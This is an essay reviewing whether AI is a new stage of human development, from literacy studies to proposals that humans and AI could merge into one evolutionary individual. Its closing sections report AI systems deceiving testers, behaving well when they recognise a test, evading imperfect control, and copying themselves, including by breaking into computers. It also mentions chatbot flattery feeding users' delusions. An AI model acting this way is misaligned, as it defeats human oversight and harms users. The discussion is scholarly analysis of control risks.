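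*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes three rounds of tests. The first gave more than 700 Vai adults tasks that included sorting and verbal reasoning. Earlier researchers had used similar tasks to argue that writing produces abstract thought. Patricia Greenfield had found that schoolchildren in Senegal could switch from sorting objects by colour to sorting them by shape or use, and could explain why, while children who hadn't been to school found this difficult. But the schoolchildren had learned to write at school, so her study couldn't separate the effects of writing from those of schooling. Among the Vai, people with more years of school did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all.

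Scribner and Cole next tested a narrower hypothesis, that literacy makes people better at analysing language. They asked people to define words, to distinguish a thing from its name, and to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Readers of Vai did slightly better on a few of these tasks, mainly the grammar one. But people's performance on one task barely predicted their performance on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that literacy had given them one general ability.

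After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and watched what the Vai did with their script. The Vai mostly wrote letters, which taxis carried between towns, but they also kept business ledgers and recorded what people brought to funerals. A letter-writer has to tell an absent reader what the letter is about, so Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave far more of the necessary information, even when explaining the game face to face. They also nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, just as Vai writers begin a letter by stating its purpose.

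Reading the script had its own effect. Vai has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers say a string of syllables aloud in different ways until it makes sense. Experienced readers were better than anyone else at understanding recorded sentences that a speaker had broken up into syllables, but they had no advantage when the speaker paused between whole words.

Writing had therefore changed what the Vai could do, even away from paper, but the changes were closely tied to how they used it. Scribner and Cole tested more than 1,000 people over the whole project. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), their book on it, treats literacy as a set of practices rather than a single mental ability. If writing by itself produced a general new stage of development, people who had used it for years should have shown some general gain, but they did not.

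The Vai, however, had few uses for their script, with no newspapers or textbooks in it and no traditional jobs that required it. Scribner and Cole accept that when a society uses writing for many different and complicated purposes, the separate skills may spread until they look like a general ability. They also warn against confusing the effects of literacy on a civilisation over centuries with its effects on one person who learns to read. A country's courts and laboratories could depend completely on writing even if learning to read made nobody more logical. Similarly, tests of chatbot users would be weak evidence about whether AI is changing what societies can do.

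Even the effects of school may be narrower than they look. LCHC describes research in the Yucatán in Mexico, where the amount of schooling varied enough for researchers to separate its effects from those of age. Schooled people did better at sorting by category and at memory tasks that reward special strategies, but no better on problems based on how familiar things work together. Cole and his co-workers wondered whether school had mainly taught people to do tasks that resemble schoolwork. They pointed out that nobody expects skill at accurate measuring and cutting to make a master carpenter a good electrician or ballet dancer.

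### Donald's stages and the four criteria

The best case for writing as a stage of human development is its effect on whole societies. The psychologist Merlin Donald made this case in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), which divides the evolution of human thought into four kinds of culture separated by three transitions. Apes live in what he calls episodic culture, in which they remember particular events but can't recall them at will. Early humans developed mimetic culture, based on gesture, imitation and deliberate practice of skills. Speech then made mythic culture possible, and people could explain their world in stories. The fourth kind, theoretic culture, depends on symbols that people store outside their heads, such as writing.

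The first two transitions involved changes in the brain, but the third was a change in technology, so it is the best precedent for AI. Donald contrasts the brain's memory traces, or engrams, with external ones, which he calls exograms. An exogram can outlast its author, and anyone can copy or rearrange it. A mathematician who writes out a forty-line proof can re-examine line 23 alone, which she could hardly do if she had to keep the whole proof in her head. Donald's scheme is an interpretation of fossils, artefacts and the behaviour of living species, so nobody can test it in the way Scribner and Cole tested the effects of literacy. His third transition was also very slow, beginning with the earliest lasting images tens of thousands of years before writing.

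Writing largely meets the four criteria when we apply them to societies. It reorganised abilities. For example, a judge with written laws can compare two clauses that no reciter ever put side by side. It became general wherever people used it for trade, law, religion and science. It passes to the next generation, though only through teaching. How hard it is to undo has depended on how many people used it. The Greeks lost writing for several centuries after their Bronze Age palaces collapsed, because few people outside the palace administration had known the script. No modern state could lose writing that way, because so many people use it, and no modern state could run its tax system without written records.

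On the same tests, AI has reorganised some kinds of work, such as programming, where people now often describe and check code that they would once have written. Its effects may yet prove more general than the Vai script's, because people use the same system for many different tasks, and by Scribner and Cole's reasoning, narrow skills might spread under those conditions. But only 21 per cent of American workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16 per cent a year before, according to figures cited by Margondai and colleagues. Most people could still go back to working without it, though perhaps not for much longer in some jobs. The next generation has barely begun to grow up with it, since a child born on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT is not yet four. AI might eventually meet the last two criteria, but nobody can know yet.

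Some writers think the series starts much earlier than writing. *Becoming human in the age of AI* (Högberg, 2026), an archaeologist's perspective article with no new data, begins with stone tools about 3.3 million years old. Högberg argues that humans cannot survive without tools and that the human brain has always changed along with them, so people are "perfectly primed" to evolve together with AI. He may be right that there was never a human mind without technology, but then AI continues a very old condition, and showing that it starts a new one takes a further argument. His confidence about adaptation is also hard to share, because one of his examples, the strengthening of human attention, took something like 60,000 years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

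### Calculators, smartphones and satellite navigation

Researchers can measure the effects of modern tools better than those of ancient ones. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's problem-solving and pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was the fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington's analysis of 54 studies (2003) found clear gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but their skills had not suffered.

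These findings are reassuring about calculators in classrooms where a teacher was also teaching arithmetic. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if schools stopped teaching arithmetic because everyone had a calculator, which is closer to what people fear from AI. The fourth-grade finding is only one result, but it suggests that it matters whether children get the tool before or after they learn the skill.

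The largest body of evidence is about older people. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of about 411,000 adults, whose average age was nearly 69. People who used computers, smartphones and the internet had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment and, in studies that followed people over time, a rate of cognitive decline about 26 per cent lower. These associations are the opposite of what would be expected if letting devices do the thinking caused decline, an idea known as "digital dementia".

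We can't conclude from this that smartphones protect the brain. The studies were observational, and people whose memory is starting to fail may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern. Benge and Scullin found that the association remained after adjusting for education, income and health, so those differences don't fully explain it. Even if the benefit is real, we would learn little from it about a new stage, because these people had learned to read, calculate and navigate decades before they owned a smartphone. The stage claim is about people who grow up with a technology and never acquire the abilities it replaces.

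Some of the evidence is less encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot in which people who relied heavily on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years, though only thirteen drivers took part in the follow-up. Margondai and colleagues also mention the well-known finding that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but add that parts of this finding have repeatedly failed to replicate.

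The history of these tools therefore gives little support to either fears of general mental decline or hopes of a general new stage. People lost or gained particular abilities, depending on what they used the tool for and what they had learned beforehand. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be different because it can compose thoughts for people, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation and left the composing to them. They call this a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

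### AI as a cultural technology and as a normal one

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should stop thinking of these models mainly as intelligent agents. They see a large model as a new way for people to use information that others have built up, which places it with writing, print and libraries. They also compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government form reduces a person's complicated life to a few categories. Large societies couldn't run without such summaries, even though they lose a lot of detail.

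Comparing AI to print and bureaucracy adds to its importance, since both changed the world enormously. The comparison also suggests a different idea of how control works. Print spread lies along with knowledge, and people gradually responded with editors, libel laws and professional standards. They controlled print through these institutions rather than by giving it the right goals. If AI is the same sort of thing, the pressing questions are about institutions, such as whose writing the models summarise, who profits, and who corrects the mistakes.

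Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same year. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will spread only as fast as organisations change. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floor and retrained workers to suit electric power.

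Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this slow spread that depending on AI would not end human control, just as depending on electricity did not. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, more human work will consist of controlling it, which includes specifying what it should do and monitoring how it does it. They don't think this requires a person to understand everything the AI does or to match its intelligence. Engineers already limit powerful systems by restricting their access, building in automatic cut-offs and auditing them afterwards. Companies also have some reason to avoid systems they can't control, because unreliable systems are bad for business, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where that isn't enough.

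In a guide to their essay later in 2025, they explained that "normal" didn't mean the effects of AI would be mundane or predictable. Around the end of that year, they also wrote a joint article with some of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI develop beyond human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. They also agreed that if such a system arrived and spread soon, it would not be normal, so they disagreed mainly about whether and when that would happen. Comparing AI with earlier technologies can't settle this, because none of them could plausibly have done nearly all human mental work.

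### Tools that make judgments

The obvious reply to both accounts is that no earlier tool produced judgments or acted without someone prompting it. A book contains the same words for every reader. A calculator answers only the sum somebody enters, and anyone can check the answer against the rules of arithmetic. AI software can propose a diagnosis, and an AI agent can order the next test without being asked.

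Industrial robots and other automatic machines could already run unattended for long periods. Vacura puts them in his fourth stage of technology, one below today's AI. He distinguishes them from AI because people plan every movement an industrial robot makes but don't plan a neural network's outputs in that way.

Farrell and colleagues argue that people have lived for centuries with systems whose judgments they neither made nor fully understood. A benefits office decides whether someone counts as disabled, and a market sets the value of a house, though no single person chose either result. This shows that AI is less unprecedented than it seems. But a benefits office is made up of people. An official can notice that a rule is producing an absurd result and refuse to apply it, and a court can make the official explain what she did. If software makes the decision, the office may have nobody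 who can refuse or explain, unless it deliberately keeps such a person. The comparison with bureaucracy is therefore weakest on these two safeguards, which are what matter most for human control.

The reply still gives more support to the claim that AI differs from earlier tools than to the claim that it is a new stage of human development. Vacura compares neural-network AI to a trained dog, which helps people with their purposes but never does quite what its trainer predicts. A guide dog makes judgments and sometimes refuses a command to cross the road, so it is very different from a white cane, but it doesn't put its owner in a new stage of human development. Unlike writing and calculators, dogs also reproduce, and people have shaped them over thousands of years by choosing which ones breed. This difference may turn out to matter more for AI.

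## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

In biology, an evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so natural selection can act on it as a whole. A dog and its owner may depend on each other for years, but they are two evolutionary individuals because each has offspring without the other, and selection acts on them separately. In a major evolutionary transition, separate individuals become parts of a new one. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies.

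If humans and AI became one evolutionary individual, that would support the claim that AI is a new stage of human development much better than anything in the history of writing does. Each new generation would inherit the change, and nobody could undo it by switching something off.

### The origin of the complex cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from two microbes that merged, a bacterium and an archaeon, which is also single-celled but belongs to a different branch of life. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes how this probably happened. The two microbes began in a loose association and evolved against each other for a long time, until the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. From then on they reproduced together, so a bacterium that weakened its host had fewer descendants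 itself, and selection favoured pairs that did well jointly. In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies its energy. Mitochondria still have some genes of their own and copy themselves, but only as parts of a cell.

The evidence comes from comparing genes. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* traces the ancestry of about 2,100 gene families found in complex cells. Half of the statistical support pointed to one group, the Asgard archaea, and smaller shares pointed to various groups of bacteria.

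For the merged cell to count as a new individual, merged cells as wholes, and not just their parts, had to differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resembled them. Honeybee colonies meet the same requirements. They differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because they come from the same queen's line. The parts still evolve, though. A cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop can outgrow its neighbours and form a tumour, so a new individual also needs ways to limit such conflicts.

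How a group begins to reproduce as a whole is difficult to explain, because selection can act only on wholes that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that an outside structure can start the reproduction, a process he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines microbes that grow in mats around the reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks and dies, cells from another drift over and start a new mat on the vacant reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. The spacing of the reeds lets the mats reproduce even though the cells have no ability of their own to reproduce as a group.

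The same article reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal amounts of two strains of one bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, in each of 60 small wells. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and used samples from each survivor to start two new ones. The green strain grows faster, and when they chose the survivors at random, it had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose by colour, yellow communities persisted. Selection on whole communities had overcome the competition inside them, though the two strains couldn't reproduce as a pair and the experimenters had to do it for them. Rainey expects that strains under such selection would eventually evolve a dependence on each other that no longer needed an experimenter. He cites a mathematical model in which this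 happens, but the experiment didn't show it.

People and AI systems have no built-in way of reproducing together either, but Rainey thinks law or custom could provide one, as the experimenters did for the bacteria.

### Turchin's levels of control

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin had earlier described the large steps in evolution as metasystem transitions, each of which adds a level of control. *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, defines such a transition as copies of a system joining into a larger one that has an additional mechanism for controlling them. In Turchin's series, controlling movement gives an animal simple reflexes, controlling reflexes lets it learn associations, controlling associations is human thinking, and controlling human thinking is culture.

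Turchin and Joslyn allow a transition with only one system in it, so an AI system that directed what people think about would add a level of control even if it never reproduced. But their definition is easy to satisfy. They count forming an army out of conscripts as a typical case, and they also count the first Fortran translator, a program that turned a user's instructions into machine code. By this standard, a new level of control could be a very small event in human development.

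They also remark in passing that the human user of an instrument such as a computer is always at the top of the hierarchy, so there is no need to mention her. That was reasonable to assume of someone programming in Fortran, but it is harder to assume of a doctor whose software decides which X-rays she sees.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

In the opinion article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (*PNAS*, September 2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that growing dependence could turn people and AI into one unit on which selection acts. They imagine an AI system, spread through the world's institutions, that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. It would not reproduce, though it might alter its own code. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early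 signs. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. As people rely on it for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it.

All of these are signs of influence and dependence, but dependence alone is not enough to make humans and AI one evolutionary individual. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this point about human societies when it discusses Yohay Carmel's attempt to decide whether they have gone through a major transition. People today rely on one another so heavily that no small group could recreate modern technology and institutions alone, but it doesn't follow that societies have offspring. By the same reasoning, even if nobody could do their job without AI, there might still be no unit of person and AI that reproduces.

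Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks what would make such a unit reproduce. An "autogenic" transition begins with something a lineage has produced from within itself, as people produced AI, rather than with separate lineages coming together, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. Most things that lineages produce, such as tools and languages, affect their evolution without becoming part of a new individual. A few become independent lineages, such as a tumour that began as the cells of one animal and now spreads from dog to dog. Rainey argues that a product could instead become part of how its makers reproduce.

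In 2023 he called transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". However, the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the later article doesn't predict a transition. The article sets out three routes by which one might happen.

### Lasting AI and reproducing AI

In one route, close to what Rainey and Hochberg described, the AI system lasts and changes but has no offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this. Companies retrain them, and the next version keeps the improvements, which Rainey compares to Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. People supply all the variation, reproduction and heredity, while AI affects which people do well. For example, if an app's rankings influence who has children with whom, they also influence which human traits become common.

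Rainey acknowledges that on this route, the person and the AI do not reproduce together. The route may also lack variation. Selection needs several wholes that differ, and one system embedded across the world would form a single whole with no competitors. In a blog post, Bownds (2025) takes the proposal to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. Those combinations would have rivals, but a culture that expands at another's expense has not reproduced. Rainey made this point about societies in 2023, comparing the process to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of the United Kingdom.

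He does describe one borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. The AI would still have no offspring, but human reproduction would depend on it.

Another route is for AI lineages to reproduce and evolve by themselves, as evolvable AI would, and then pair up with people. An AI lineage is a set of AI copies that share an inherited design, such as a model family and its successors. If people and AI both did better together than apart, their interests might come to coincide, as those of the two microbes did.

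Here the AI side would have variation, reproduction and heredity of its own. Current AI has something like them, since model families have successors and companies make enormous numbers of copies. But the companies decide what to copy and what to change, and Rainey concedes that the line between evolution and design would blur. The bigger gap is that no AI system's copying depends on any particular person having children. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* describes an argument by Van Baalen and Jansen that partners are unlikely to give up their "evolutionary sovereignty" if either spends part of its life cycle outside the partnership, because their interests can't then fully coincide. A commercial model that works for millions of people spends nearly all its time outside its partnership with any one of them. The article adds that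 Van Baalen and Jansen left out the possibility that traits useful for living alone are a disadvantage in a partnership, or the reverse, so their rule may have exceptions. Even so, it is a strong argument against a merger between a person and a widely used model.

### The child who inherits an AI

Rainey thinks the clearest candidate is his remaining route, in which parents pass AI on to their children. His example starts with a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device and, when people have a child, requires the contents of a parent's device to be put onto a new device for the child.

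Suppose a woman's AI assistant has learned over twenty years how to advise her about health, money and other people. Her daughter receives a copy, which keeps learning from the daughter, whose own children receive copies of that version. Each pair of person and assistant differs from other pairs. A pair reproduces whenever the person has a child, and the child's pair resembles the parent's in both genes and software. The law provides the scaffold, as the experimenters did for the bacteria, and all three requirements are met without anyone altering human biology or teaching a computer to reproduce.

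Selection could then favour assistants whose users have more children, even if those assistants aren't the best ones for their users. An assistant that steered people away from long training and towards early marriage might spread faster than one that made them happy. Rainey writes in his magazine essay that selection would promote traits that suit the new unit "irrespective of negative consequences for the lower-level units."

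He also asks whether the contents should come from one parent or both. The analogy with mitochondria favors one, since inheriting mitochondria from both parents would probably create conflicts that harm the offspring. His main worry is that a government or a religious movement could tamper with what the copied assistants encourage, and that every later generation would start from the altered version.

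Some pieces of this arrangement exist. Parents pass old phones to their children with the apps still on them, and a child's new device often comes with the family's subscriptions. But no rule makes this inheritance reliable. A child can pick a different assistant from her mother's, and the company will almost certainly have replaced the mother's model before the child grows up. An assistant's saved notes might survive the change, but the new model could use them quite differently. The resemblance between the mother-assistant pair and the child-assistant pair is therefore weak and can disappear in one generation.

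Time is another problem. Rogers and McConnell's 35 rounds took 70 days, but the same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years, and AI has changed greatly in the last five. Deskilling could make people depend on their assistants much sooner, but it doesn't require selection among families and doesn't produce a new individual.

Rainey considers the objection that his argument would apply equally well to a hammer. Hammers also affect how people fare, and people also hand them down and improve them. He replies that AI learns from a person and responds to her as she acts, so the two could become dependent on each other much more quickly. This is true, but it is a difference in speed. People and their hammers would meet the same three requirements if the law made parents pass their hammers on to their children and some hammers helped their owners raise more children.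 So meeting the requirements is not very impressive by itself, and how much the AI does for the pair matters at least as much.

### The firm that copies itself

Companies vary and compete, and they don't have to wait for anyone to grow up, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short paper from the University of Vienna, Schönfeldt explains that few firms do so regularly because it costs a lot to train people and move a whole organisational structure to a new place.

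AI agents could make it cheap to copy a firm. Suppose a firm's agents hold its routines, knowledge, training materials and decision-making rules. The owners copy the agents to another city and hire local people, whom the agents train. The new firm resembles the old one because it runs on the same software. If it does well, it sends copies of its own agents elsewhere, with whatever they have learned since. Firms that can't get enough money or customers leave no copies. After several rounds, the surviving firms would be those whose agents and working practices together are best at producing more such firms. Rainey expects these firms to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's decisions.

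This looks more likely than the inherited assistant scenario. Businesses already have a motive for it, and each round might take a year or two rather than a generation. Franchises have copied manuals and training into new branches for decades, though a branch seldom founds branches of its own. Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary, and he reached them by reasoning alone, without studying actual firms.

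But the firm would differ from the complex cell in how it reproduces. The bacterium reproduced inside the new individual, whereas the firm would recruit people from outside and let them go again, and their children wouldn't belong to it. The organisation would reproduce with human positions in it, while the human lineage carried on separately. It is therefore doubtful that people and AI would have merged. Employees could resign, unlike mitochondria, but that might not help them very much if every employer in their trade ran on the same kind of software.

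### Who would be in command

Rainey argues that if selection came to act on people and AI together, people would lose autonomy, because the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants beyond it. This is partly true by definition, since a transition is an event after which the parts no longer reproduce separately, and an association whose parts still did so wouldn't count as one. But the definition doesn't determine which part ends up directing the others, and the complex cell is a worrying precedent on that question.

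The archaeon and the bacterium began as two free-living organisms. The archaeon's line became the nucleus, the centre of information and regulation. The bacterium's line lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which the cell can't do without but which doesn't direct it. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that started the process. People made AI, but that wouldn't affect selection on the combined unit. If AI were better placed to coordinate information, reproduction and development, people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential to the combined unit but not directing it.

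The comparison between people and mitochondria is imperfect. In the Max Planck Institute's scenario, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Mitochondria provide energy, but the cell's reproduction depends largely on the nucleus. People would therefore do the mitochondrion's job and part of the nucleus's, and whoever controls reproduction has a good deal of power over future generations. Whether people kept that power would depend on who made the rules about having children, as in Rainey's borderline case.

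Hochberg is less alarmed than Rainey. In the institute's statement, he says such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a cell's stability benefits the cell, and we can infer little from it about whether a person would want to be part of a similar unit. Rainey thinks people today would probably be horrified by the result, while people inside the merged unit would have little awareness of having been anything else. If they were content, that would be poor evidence that they had kept control, because they might no longer be able to form goals that the unit didn't serve.

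Humans and AI are nowhere near becoming one evolutionary individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adopts Boomsma's idea that the main threshold is crossed when some members' bodies are irreversibly committed to a helper's role, as with a worker insect that can never become a queen. Even someone who depends on AI for everything she does at work can still have children without it.

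The theory also gives some guidance about control before any threshold is reached. The inherited assistant depends at first on a scaffold of rules and customs, such as a duty to pass on a device, and the copied firm depends on an owner's decision to copy its agents. People can refuse to make such rules, limit such copying, or require that a child be free to delete what she inherits. This is ordinary external control, and it would work best early, because Rainey expects the scaffold to become unnecessary once the parts depend on each other. He warns that people may miss the moment, because AI first appears as a tool and they may go on treating it as one after it has become part of how they organise themselves. He also allows that powerful AI systems might impose the rules themselves, and that people and AI might come to reproduce together through features of their partnership, without any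 scaffold. Refusing to make the rules would not prevent either outcome. According to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the *PNAS* article aims to help people steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency.

### Evolutionary and cognitive individuals

A unit that evolves as a whole does not necessarily think as a whole. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts Rainey and Hochberg's question and also asks what would make a person and an AI together a *cognitive* individual. Shi answers that the two would have to keep and revise a shared store of representations about who did what, where and when, which both could use for many purposes. The mother and daughter with their inherited assistants might meet all of Rainey's requirements but not this one.

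Shi distinguishes five levels of integration. At the first and lowest, a person uses AI for a task and can stop without reorganising their habits. At the second, which Shi considers common today, AI supports a mental process that the person still directs. At the third, the person and the AI have stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's. At the fourth, which AI agents may make possible, a shared record makes the pair's future depend on its history. The fifth is the shared body of representations, which Shi's table lists as "Not established". Heavy dependence is not sufficient, since a driver may be lost without satellite navigation, yet it remains an outside support.

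The proposal is useful because Shi says what would count as evidence. Suppose a man and his AI assistant both keep a record of a family quarrel. If he remembers a detail, the assistant's record should change, and if the assistant brings something up, his later memory should measurably change. The shared version should persist between conversations and affect how he plans the next visit and how he feels about his brother, not just what he says about the quarrel. Researchers could test for each of these effects. If they found only that he can't manage without the assistant, that would show only dependence.

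Shi also requires that the pair correct its errors in ways that preserve the human's authorship and control. This is a sensible requirement for a product, but an odd test of whether two things form one mind. By that test, a pair in which the AI had taken charge could never count as a cognitive individual, however closely its parts were joined, so the definition would rule out the worst case Rainey describes. It seems better to ask separately whether the parts think as one and which of them is in control. Shi's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that designers should keep stored records apart from the software that draws conclusions from them and from the authority to act, so that a person can inspect, reinterpret or delete what the AI has kept.

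### Hybrid cognition spaces

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane, Hochberg and colleagues, 2026) classifies combinations of people and AI along three axes: how complex the AI's thinking is, how much control the person keeps through feedback, and how rich and lasting the exchange between them is. In instrumental hybrids, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the AI is simple and the person directs it. In cooperative hybrids, such as a person who uses a language model as a collaborator, both sides are complex but loosely coupled, and only while their goals overlap. In integrated hybrids, the AI is complex and the exchange is so extensive that perceiving and deciding are spread across both.

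Solé and colleagues call integrated hybrids both the most scalable form of coupling and the most fragile. Tight coupling shortens the path between an action and its correction. A person who is still monitoring can catch mistakes quickly, which may make the pair sturdier than a looser one, but without monitoring, mistakes build on each other just as quickly. They call this unmonitored condition "humanbot" and trace it to isolation, emotional imbalance or attachment to a chatbot that constantly approves of its user. Intelligent people can fall into it too. A man who spends every evening explaining his theory to a program that praises it may have nobody left who would tell him it is wrong.

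This warning is based on argument and some reported cases, including the excessive flattery and reinforcement of delusions that the paper attributes to GPT-4o. Solé and colleagues place systems on their maps relative to one another without measuring the distances, so "most fragile" is a judgment rather than a finding. According to its caption, the diagram of human–AI pairs also uses the person's cognitive complexity as an axis, where the text uses how much control the person has. The difference matters because control separates the sturdy integrated hybrids from the fragile ones.

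Solé and colleagues also sketch a way evolution could act on people and AI without either reproducing. Ideas and turns of phrase would evolve as they pass between people and language models. In their equations, an idea's share of all that people and models write grows when it spreads better than the average idea, and also when other ideas mutate into it. People and models both remember ideas they have encountered, though people forget faster, and both tend to produce variants of the ones they have encountered most. An idea could therefore persist in models after people had lost interest in it, and later come back. They only outline this model and don't fit it to data. If it is right, it describes a change in how culture evolves, which is closer to the effect of print than to the merging of two cells.

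They say that the joint evolution of people and AI need not produce stable higher-level individuals. That would require a way to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict between the two, and without it they expect harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy. So people could lose control without any such transition. For example, a woman whose chatbot has fed a delusion may lose her job and her friends without becoming part of a new evolutionary individual.

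## Evolutionary models of human control over AI reproduction

AI could evolve without merging with people. An AI system is evolvable if its copies inherit variations and spread according to how well they do. Human control over such systems would depend largely on who decides what to copy.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article in *PNAS* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and which systems to copy, as when a developer tries many versions of a model's instructions and keeps the ones that score best. In an "ecosystem" setting, nobody chooses which systems are copied, and those that copy themselves best in their surroundings become common. Researchers have built small, sealed ecosystems of this kind. In one, Tierra, programs compete for a computer's memory and processing time, and over many generations some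 become parasites on others.

Müller and colleagues fear that breeding AI could turn into the second kind of evolution. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, gives their reasons. Farmers could breed cattle for milk for thousands of years without making them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which a system would need to deceive its breeders. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The three therefore want AI reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

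Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI might replace or dominate people, unlike the merger that Rainey describes. AI wouldn't need to become more intelligent than people first, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

### Boudry's reply that AI is domesticated

The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to evolving that way. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI is domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers want helpful and obedient systems, and companies copy those. Boudry and Friederich think AI would evolve selfishness only if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, which they concede could be a grave danger.

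The two sides classify some of the same systems differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write an altered version, and tests that version on programming problems. It also gets better at altering itself, so Müller and colleagues think it is getting closer to being an ecosystem. Boudry seems right about this case. He points out that people chose the programming problems, and success on them largely decides which agents have successors.

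Openly released models are harder to classify. Müller and colleagues note that anyone can copy and modify them, and that users may select for addictiveness or the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and an AI system that criminals select for hacking serves the criminals' purposes, much as an addictive cigarette serves a tobacco company's. This is a good reason not to call the system selfish, but it is less reassuring about control, because the criminals' victims can't change or stop the system, and nobody can make all the breeders stop at once.

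Boudry also denies that selecting for cognitive ability makes AI harder to control. Chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. They show that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance. But they can only choose moves on a board, so they don't show that an AI agent that can write software and use other computers would remain easy to stop.

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, an AI system, unlike a dog, might behave well because it has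 recognised that it is being tested.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future copying does not depend on whom it fools. This is doubtful where companies use tests to decide what to release, since a model that passes by misleading its testers does get copied. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, but they can do this only when they notice the deception.

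In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Copying alone is not evolution, but a system that can copy itself can produce successors without a breeder's approval.

The remaining dispute is mostly about urgency. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm of going without a technology, as in the opposition to nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so people who disagree about how close the danger is can agree on the ban.

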